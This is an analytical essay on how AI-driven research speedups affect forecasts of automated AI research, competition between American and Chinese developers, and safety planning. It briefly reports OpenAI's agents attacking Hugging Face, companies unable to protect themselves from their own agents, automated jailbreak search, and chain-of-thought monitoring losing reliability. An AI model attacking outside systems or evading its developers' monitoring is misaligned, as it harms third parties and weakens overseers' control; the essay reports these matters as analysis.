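Growth in the total stock of chips has slowed less than growth in sales. The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and it grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Li measured in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. It therefore went through about a fifth fewer doublings in that year than in an average year since 2022.

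Training compute for the largest models has grown faster than either, at 4- to 5-fold a year. Companies cannot sustain that rate indefinitely if their supply of chips grows more slowly. If growth in training compute slowed from 4.5-fold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip sales grow, c would be 0.61.

| Software multiplier | Six baseline years take, if training compute keeps its old growth | If it grows 2.5-fold a year | If its growth halves |
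|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8 years | 5.7 years | 6 years |
| 2 | 4 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 3 | 3 years | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

An overall multiplier of 1.7 would fall to 1.5 under the middle assumption, and the wait would rise from 3.5 years to 4. The true loss could be larger, because a company short of chips also runs fewer experiments, an effect not included in the table. But newer chips are much better at running AI agents. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so labour uplift can keep rising while training compute slows.

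The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a similar allowance in February 2026. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which would move those events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and hiring to delay them further, before counting any help from AI.

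### When progress feeds on itself

The multiplier may change over time, because better AI speeds up research further but faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if λ/β in the research production function is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, adds the effect of fixed computing power:

r = λ × α / β

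As before, α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but they still share the same amount of computing power for experiments. With α at 0.5, λ/β must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate, and with α at 0.3 it must exceed 3.3.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Davidson's central estimate in 2025 was about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI's estimates are so uncertain that 1.6 lies within the error bars of three of its four methods. The historical data mostly come from years when staff and computing power grew together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

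Training time slows the loop further. A discovery about how to train models helps the AI researchers only after the company has trained a new model with it. If a training run takes three months, the company can wait or cut the run to one month, which uses a third of the computing power and gives up part of the gain. The AI Futures Project added training runs to its forecasting model in August 2026, and its simulated takeoffs became somewhat slower.

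#### One case on each side of 1

Suppose software efficiency used to double twice a year and AI has just raised that to four times a year, a software multiplier of 2. AI now does all the research, computing power is fixed, λ is 1 and α is 0.5. The software multiplier after t years is:

2 / (1 − 4 × ln 2 × β(r − 1) × t)

An r of 1.2 corresponds to a β of 0.42, and an r of 0.8 to a β of 0.63.

| Years | Software multiplier, r = 1.2 | Software multiplier, r = 0.8 |
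|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 26 | 0.8 |

Six baseline years of software progress take 2.2 years when r is 1.2 and 5.3 years when it is 0.8. With a constant multiplier of 2, they would take 3 years. Progress under the two values of r is fairly similar for the first year, so someone with imprecise measurements could easily confuse them.

When r is 1.2, the formula gives infinite speed after 4.3 years. Software would approach some physical limit before then, and r would fall. When r is 0.8, progress ends up slower than it was before AI, because the old pace depended on staff and computing power growing, and this example holds both fixed.

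Growing computing power changes the second case. If it rises 2.5-fold a year, the multiplier at an r of 0.8 climbs to 3.2 after one year and levels off at about 5.3. At an r of 0.5, it levels off at about 1.3. The speedup can therefore be large and lasting even with an r below 1, as long as companies keep adding chips.

The loop is weaker than in these examples as long as people still do part of the research. The multiplier can also rise for a while because AI takes over more tasks, whether or not r exceeds 1. A rising multiplier in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that an explosion will follow.

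### The August 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project tries to date the later stages of this process. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Their simplest model assumes that the uplift in coding, minus 1, grows exponentially. It needs three numbers, for which Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were:

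- a present coding uplift of 2
- a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1
- an uplift of 20 at the point where the Automated Coder arrives

The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

| Change to one number | Arrival |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.5 | October 2028 |
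| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |

The doubling time matters most, and the evidence for it is weak. Anthropic's staff surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers. They argue that staff exaggeration should not distort the trend unless it is getting worse. But the 1.25 figure was a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was an average from a different survey, so part of the rise may come from the change in method.

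The full model also has two other ways to set the date, based on the length of coding tasks AI can complete and on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo took some confidence from all three giving similar dates. But he chose the inputs to all three himself, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have subconsciously influenced its choices.

The three forecasters' final views differed far more than the three methods did.

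| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Eli Lifland chose later dates than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had done the same with an earlier model, choosing 2030 for a similar milestone when the model gave December 2028, and he thought events since then had favoured the later date. Brendan Halstead suggested that uplift might grow more slowly if AI's judgement and alignment improve more slowly than its technical skill.

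Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had already moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 by April, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

### The November revision

METR's report on Anthropic, published less than three months after Lifland and colleagues' August forecast, implied a multiplier of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a multiplier that high by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent. In August, they had judged real progress to be 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, but AI's contribution now seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario.

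They switched to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They used several methods to estimate when it would be reached.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
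| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that reach 1.7 by November | February 2027 |

The first row is the most relevant to a bounded speedup because its method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating. It still gives a date in 2027. If AI is already close to human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, a constant multiplier is enough to close the gap within a year.

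That closeness is hard to verify. Halstead noted in August that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in preliminary tests, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. Doing well on those tasks is a different skill from choosing a direction for a year of research.

The February date in the last row is the least convincing. The simulations that reach a multiplier of 1.7 by November are at the extreme end of the model's range, and in the typical one of these, AI had already matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. Lifland and colleagues got a later date when they also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May to fit a slower start.

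A measurement that was very unlikely under a model may itself be wrong. Suppose a reader starts with a 4 per cent chance that the multiplier is at least 1.7. If METR's findings are five times as likely when that is true as when it is false, the reader should raise that chance to about 17 per cent. Lifland and colleagues had evidence besides METR's report, and they can reasonably trust it more than their old model. But filtering the simulations treats 1.7 as settled, although METR would not be surprised if the acceleration it measured were as low as 1.3.

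All of them nevertheless now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors and reached no firm conclusion about why the old model had failed.

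### Extending the trend to superintelligence

Cotra subtitled her analysis of METR's report "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She thinks a reasonable default is that researchers will keep speeding up as AI improves.

The next table shows how much difference compounding makes by extending, in three ways, the path on which the overall multiplier rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. Over those six months, the part of the multiplier above 1 grew 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7.

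| After November 2026 | Multiplier in May 2027 | Multiplier in November 2027 | Six baseline years completed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | May 2030 |
| It rises by 0.5 every six months | 2.2 | 2.7 | January 2029 |
| The part above 1 grows 3.5-fold every six months | 3.5 | 9.6 | January 2028 |

The same two numbers fit dates more than two years apart. Only the last row resembles Cotra's extrapolation, and it depends on a starting value that nobody measured well. If the multiplier in May was 1.4 instead of 1.2, the part above 1 grew only 1.75-fold in six months. Compounding at that rate gives a multiplier of about 3.1 in November 2027 instead of 9.6.

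Another METR assessment in May 2027 could probably distinguish the last row from the first. Separating the first two rows would be difficult, because the interval around METR's main result this year ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

### Other forecasts since METR's report

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen in an interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was influenced by METR's finding and by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

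The results in mathematics are important evidence because they do not depend on METR. They show that AI can make original discoveries, but in a field where a computer can often check the answer. The agreement among Christiano, Cotra and the AI Futures Project is weaker support than it looks, because they all rely heavily on the same report about one company.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Unless there is a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

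Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In a discussion with Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that software progress would sustain itself over many orders of magnitude within three years, with the supply of computing power and real-world data held fixed. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether r exceeds 1 and stays there, which METR did not measure.

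*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that even a Superhuman AI Researcher might not lead quickly to AI that beats experts at everything. AI research happens mostly on computers, while other kinds of work may require data that is slow to collect. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for so much data to disappear once automated research speeds up. That is possible, but evidence of faster AI research at Anthropic supports only his premise that research will speed up.

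Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers as much as the forecasts require. He calculates that if AI had made them seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI. The answers in OpenAI's survey imply that AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

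That comparison probably understates AI's total effect. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's researchers were comparing the newest AI with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, rather than with no AI. Their answers are more informative about the gain since then, the same period in which Anthropic's progress sped up. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher.

If a milestone is six years away at the baseline pace, an overall multiplier of 1.11 would bring it forward by about seven months, and a multiplier of 1.7 would bring it forward by two and a half years. If extra computing power for experiments caused half of Anthropic's acceleration, AI's own multiplier would be 1.45, which would bring the milestone forward by nearly two years. The extra computing power would bring Anthropic's date forward further, but only for as long as the company could keep adding it at the faster rate.

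## Judging the effect on competition between companies and countries

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A twofold speedup in AI progress could stretch a lead of that size to 19 months within a year, or shrink it to three and a half. The result depends on which developers get the speedup and when each one gets it.

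### The arithmetic of leads

Suppose two developers both move at the baseline pace and one is seven months ahead. If the leader speeds up to an overall multiplier of m and the follower doesn't, the gap grows by m − 1 baseline months every month:

gap after t months = 7 + (m − 1) × t

Now suppose the follower gets the same speedup once its AI is as good as the leader's was when the leader sped up, which happens seven months later. By then the leader has gained an extra 7 × (m − 1) baseline months, so the gap settles at 7m baseline months. The follower is still seven calendar months behind, but each of those months now contains more progress.

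If the leader and the follower both become m times faster on the same day, perhaps because they rent the same AI system, the gap stays at seven months of work at the baseline pace. The follower can then cover it in 7/m calendar months.

The table gives the gap in baseline months for each case.

| m | Leader alone, after one year | Leader alone, after two years | Follower speeds up seven months later | Both speed up at once |
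|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13 | 19 | 10.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 19 | 31 | 14 | 7 |
| 3 | 31 | 55 | 21 | 7 |

Published lags can understate a growing lead because they measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. After a year in which only the leader advances at double speed, that lag is 9.5 months. But the follower, still at its old pace, needs 19 months to reach the leader's present level.

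### Measured gaps between developers

Most estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A US government evaluation put the gap at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

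*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the shortest of these lags. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days, because a lag grows every day until the developer releases something better. If a developer releases a model every six months and is two months behind at each release, its lag grows from two months to eight between releases and averages five. American limits on computing power could lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Releasing once a year would raise the average lag in this example to eight months.

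#### The choice of tests

*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60 per cent of it uses private questions or answers, and the gap between the best open and closed models widened from 3 points to 12. The new version also has more scientific and coding work, so private questions may not explain the whole change.

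Kimi had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version of the tests, but by early December it was twelfth, with 47 points to the leader's 65 (祁, 2026). *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese commentary that reports these results, defends the new tests as closer to the work people now want from AI.

The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, but about half the leader's score on a test of scientific research tasks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that an earlier version, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 per cent on cyberattack skills, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. In one test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a model is given a known software flaw and must build a working attack.

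Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute drew the opposite conclusion from Kimi K3. In his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", he argues that the model overturned the belief that China lags by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Developers choose which results to publish, so the government and private tests deserve more weight.

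(A gap in scores can look much smaller than a gap in time. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent.)

#### Shorter lags at a faster pace

The British figures seem to show Chinese developers catching up, but the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their research. Both can be true, because each month of lag represents more progress when the frontier moves faster. The middle of the British range fell from 8 months to 5.5. If the frontier now moves at 1.4 times its old pace, METR's figure for models from all developers, 5.5 months equal 7.7 months of progress at the old pace. At 1.9 times, METR's figure for Anthropic, they equal 10.5. The gap in progress may therefore have stayed about the same or grown.

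Epoch AI's figures fit this reading. Since January 2026, open-weight models have been behind by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index. In August, the AI Futures Project used a growth rate of 15 points a year, at which 8 points would take 6.4 months. Gaining them in four months implies a pace 1.6 times as fast. This calculation is rough because a few large releases can shift both averages.

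### How a speedup spreads to rivals

A company can give its own researchers a new model months before it sells access to anyone else. If it sells access immediately, rivals speed up at the same time. If it waits d months, rivals lose d × (m − 1) baseline months of progress, where m is the research speed multiplier. With a six-month wait, they lose 3 baseline months if m is 1.5, 6 if m is 2 and 12 if m is 3.

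Rivals lose that amount only once if the speedup is bounded, but they keep falling further behind if the multiplier keeps rising. In the scenario where the multiplier rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, a rival that got equivalent help six months later would have a multiplier of 1.2 in November, and would be falling behind by another half a month of baseline research each month.

Some known delays are short. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. At a multiplier of 2, a six-week delay sets rivals back about 1.4 baseline months. Adding the same delay to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at release would bring it to about 106 days. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached his scores earlier with private models.

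The delay may now be getting longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said the gap between the power of AI and people's control over it is widening dangerously fast. *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reports that both companies have far more advanced models than the ones they sell, and that people inside them have discussed keeping future models for internal use only. If a company did that for safety reasons but still used the models for research, only it would get the speedup, and its lead would grow as in the "leader alone" columns.

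#### Copying and theft

Rivals can also catch up through distillation, training a model on another model's answers. 祁 argues that American companies are now restricting this, which forces their rivals to rely more on their own computing power, data and original methods. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of the crackdown on distillation. Distillation transfers a model's abilities, but it does not by itself teach a rival how to run research with thousands of AI agents.

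If much of the speedup comes from how a company organises its agents, a few employees could spread it by changing jobs, because they can take that knowledge with them. They would be less able to spread a speedup that comes from an unreleased model, since they could describe the model but not take it.

Anthropic evidently thinks some of its knowledge would help rivals, since it gave that as its reason for redacting METR's report. When a House of Commons committee asked for the missing information, White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined on the company's behalf and repeated that reason. In a letter of the same title, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy and wrote that this reasoning reinforced concerns about companies putting competition ahead of public safety. The redactions are weak evidence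 of how much of the speedup could transfer to rivals, because any company would protect commercially sensitive information. But if Anthropic is right, its speedup depends partly on know-how, and keeping that know-how secret slows the spread of the speedup to other companies.

Theft could close a gap much faster. Lifland and colleagues expect that if American companies train a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet protect themselves from their own AI agents, although they might protect model weights better. A thief with the weights can use the model at once, without the computers needed to train it from the recipe.

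#### Unequal computing power

A thief or imitator with fewer computers would fall behind again. Suppose a follower has as many researchers as the leader but a quarter of the computing power, and both grow at the usual rates. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the follower has half the leader's research effort. If effort triples every year, this puts it 7.6 months behind in software. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, having a quarter as much puts it 11 months behind in computing. Overall, the follower trails by about nine months if it discovers everything for itself. With an eighth of the computing power, it trails by about 14 months.

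The AI Futures Project estimates, with little confidence, that China has 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the leading Chinese companies have at most a quarter of their American rivals' computing power, lags of four to seven months suggest that they either use it better or copy a good deal. According to 祁, Chinese companies have made better use of it through more efficient training methods and model designs. DW reports that American chip restrictions pushed them towards open models built on "good enough" technology.

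A follower that rents an American model over the internet also gets a smaller multiplier from it than the leader does. The follower can match the leader's labour uplift, but its researchers still wait longer for experiments.

### Economic models of racing

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers model a patent race in which two companies have to complete a series of steps to win a prize, and neither can be sure when its next step will succeed. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. In their earlier model without chance, a follower that is far enough behind gives up because continuing would only waste money.

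The models don't include safety, but if safety work takes staff and time away from research, a company has most reason to cut it when a rival is close. A private speedup that widens the gap should then weaken the incentive to cut safety work after a while. A shared speedup probably strengthens that incentive, because it brings the prize nearer for both companies while leaving the same number of steps between them. These conclusions assume that there is a single prize and that companies can't copy each other. A leader that expects rivals to steal its methods still has a reason to cut safety work, however large its lead.

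Companies that sell better AI every few months fit a different economic model more closely. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that British companies innovated most in industries with moderate competition, and less in those with very little or a great deal. Companies level with their rivals innovate to escape the competition, while companies that are behind gain little by catching up, because competing with an equal rival would keep their profits low.

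A research speedup makes it easier for a company to pull ahead of its rivals. When companies are nearly level, this strengthens their incentive to move resources from safety to research, especially because a slightly better model can take customers from a rival. That assumes customers can't tell which product is safer. If they or regulators can, a company may be able to pull ahead by being safer. A speedup that only the leader has weakens the incentive to move resources to research for a company far behind, because it has less hope of catching up. The British evidence is about patents, so applying it to safety is an inference.

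#### A model with safety in it

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which precautions slow each team down. The first team to finish wins, and its safety level, s, is its chance of avoiding disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's abilities. Let s be the leader's safety level, Δ the leader's lead divided by the time that full precautions take, and e the teams' enmity, from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the second team cuts its precautions just enough to overtake, it wins with a safety level of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s × (1 − e) to it. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

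Suppose full precautions take 12 months, enmity is 1 and the leader starts 7 months ahead. The table shows the result after a year with a multiplier of 2.

| Who speeds up | Time the rival needs to catch up | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 months | 58% | 42% |
| Leader alone | 19 months | 100% | None |
| Both, the rival seven months later | 7 months | 58% | 42% |
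| Both at once | 3.5 months | 29% | 71% |

The same multiplier can remove the risk or nearly double it, depending on the case. The last row assumes that precautions still take 12 months. If AI halves that time too, the safety level returns to 58 per cent, so the result depends heavily on whether AI speeds up safety work as much as other research. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls to 42 per cent in the last row and to zero in all the others. The percentages come from made-up inputs, but the ranking of the cases does not depend on the exact numbers.

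*Racing to the precipice* also finds that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It finds that more information can increase the danger too, which is a surprising argument for secrecy about how fast a company is moving. That argument does not apply to the confidential disclosure Byrne asked for, because rivals would learn nothing from it.

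*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the United States as having three companies at the frontier and China as having dozens of strong developers. But when the teams know where they stand, only the leader and its nearest rival affect the safety level. In early December, OpenAI and Google were each three points behind Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi was 18 behind. The top score had risen by seven points in about six weeks, so a three-point gap is a lead of very little time.

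With such a small lead, the model predicts almost no safety even without a speedup. Real companies do take precautions, which suggests that the model leaves out important restraints, such as the law, reputation and employees who refuse to cut corners. The model also assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything, which is a poor fit for a bounded speedup. If the runner-up has a similar product a few months later and can still make a profit, companies lose less by coming second and have less reason to take risks.

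### Whether bounded gains change rankings

A moderate speedup may well leave the rankings unchanged, because most developers have similar AI tools or will have them within months. By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, even though the Chinese lag has varied between 4 and 14 months.

A speedup that only the leader has may still bring only a limited lead. The "leader alone" columns assume that the leader's *progress* stays m times as fast. If only its research *effort* stays m times as large, it uses up the easy ideas sooner and its progress slows back towards the old pace. When effort normally triples every year, doubling it once is equivalent to being 7.6 months further along, so the extra lead in software levels off at 7.6 months. It levels off at 4.4 months if effort is multiplied by 1.5, and at 12 months if effort is multiplied by 3. If software accounts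 for half of all progress, the overall leads are half as large.

A research speedup can make a lead matter more without changing the ranking. If research moves twice as fast, a seven-month lead equals 14 months of progress at the baseline pace. That could be the difference between a model that helps with cyberattacks and one that carries them out alone. A country's defenders would then face a larger gap in ability even though the published lag was still seven months.

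The ranking of the leading American companies is much easier to change than the ranking of countries. Doubling research effort at one company alone would eventually add almost four baseline months to its overall lead, probably more than now separates the top three. But those companies all have strong AI tools, so any advantage depends on the difference between their multipliers. If Anthropic's multiplier were 1.7 and OpenAI's were 1.5, Anthropic would gain 2.4 baseline months on OpenAI in a year. METR has measured the pace inside only one of these companies, and its lower figure for models from all developers does not show how much faster any particular rival is moving.

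## Deciding what the speedup changes in safety planning

Suppose an AI company needs 12 months to put a new safeguard in place. If AI progress runs at 1.5 times its old pace, the company's models will improve as much in that time as they would have in 18 months at the old pace. At twice the old pace, they will make 24 months' worth of progress, and at three times the old pace, 36 months' worth. With a threefold speedup, a safeguard designed for the model expected next year may therefore have to work on one its designers did not expect for three years.

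AI can also shorten the twelve months by speeding up safety work, but it speeds up some kinds a great deal and others hardly at all. Planners therefore need to know which parts of a plan are limited by calendar time and which by how much research people can do.

### Calendar time and research time

Legislatures take about as long to pass a law however good AI becomes. Standards bodies must wait for their members to agree, and companies then need time to comply. Outside review is slow too. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, almost four months later. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in seven months.

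Safety arguments based on experience also need calendar time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that current ones have severe, hidden misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Faster progress gives the company fewer months of experience before each jump in ability, which weakens the argument.

Research is the bottleneck for other work, such as searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal with an automated system on 6 October, after seven and a half months instead of ten and a half. But at 1.9 times the old pace, seven and a half months brings about as much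 progress as 14 months did before, so Anthropic finished early by the calendar but possibly late relative to its own models' progress.

Security falls in between. OpenAI began isolating its research systems more strictly within weeks of its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. But it had to check each type of research work before restarting it, and many types were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that AI models will soon do most security work. If so, much of this work will speed up, although people may still want to approve the results themselves.

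The least certain case is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. AI helps most where a computer can check the answer, and nobody has a reliable automatic check for whether a model is trustworthy. Existing methods can also stop working as models improve, so some safety research goes into replacing them. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that companies can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning to spot bad behaviour.

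### A twelve-month safeguard

Suppose half of the twelve-month project takes fixed time and the other half is research. If AI makes the research k times as fast:

time needed = 6 + 6/k months

progress in the meantime = m × (6 + 6/k) baseline months

The table shows how many baseline months of AI progress take place before the safeguard is ready.

| Speed of the safety research | m = 1.5 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
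|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| Half the gain of AI progress (k = 1.25, 1.5 or 2) | 16 | 20 | 27 |
| Same multiplier as AI progress | 15 | 18 | 24 |
| Twice that multiplier | 12 | 15 | 21 |
| Instant | 9 | 12 | 18 |

Speeding up safety research by the same multiplier, m, as AI progress fully compensates only if the whole project is research. If half of the project takes a fixed amount of time, the research would have to be instant to keep the total at 12 baseline months when m is 2, and even instant research would not be enough when m is 3.

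Shortening the fixed part can therefore help more than speeding up the research. If AI progress and safety research both go twice as fast, AI makes 18 months of progress, measured at the baseline pace, before the safeguard is ready. Doubling the speed of safety research again cuts this to 15 months, while halving the fixed part cuts it to 12. A company could shorten the fixed part by, for example, giving outside reviewers access while it is still building the safeguard.

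Safety research might speed up more than AI progress as a whole. With equal weights, an overall multiplier of 2 requires a labour uplift of about 9. Safety work that needs little computing power could get almost all of that uplift, and the project would then finish after about 13 baseline months. But OpenAI warns that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

The speedup also changes when work has to start. The next table gives the latest start for a twelve-month project that must be ready before a given milestone.

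| m | Milestone six baseline years away | Milestone two baseline years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 5 years | In 1 year |
| 1.5 | In 3 years | In 4 months |
| 2 | In 2 years | Now |
| 3 | In 1 year | 4 months ago |

Even a threefold speedup leaves a year to prepare for the distant milestone. The safeguard can be ready before the nearer milestone if the speedup is 1.5 times, but not if it is threefold.

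### The thresholds companies use

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current version took effect on 8 July 2026. It contains a threshold for automated research that the company can meet in two ways, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, subject to these conditions:

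- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The last condition means that a speedup known to stop at a factor of 2 would not meet the threshold. AI does not have to cause the whole doubling, so the second condition is easier to meet than it may sound. If the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise, AI alone multiplies the pace by only 1.8.

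Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own thresholds. The table uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has said it will revise.

| Company | Threshold for the pace of progress | Threshold for what AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the pace without AI | Replace all its researchers at competitive cost |
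| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than in the past, with no number | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
| OpenAI ("critical" level) | Five times the pace of 2024, for several months | Outperform human research scientists |

OpenAI also has a lower level, "high", for AI that helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

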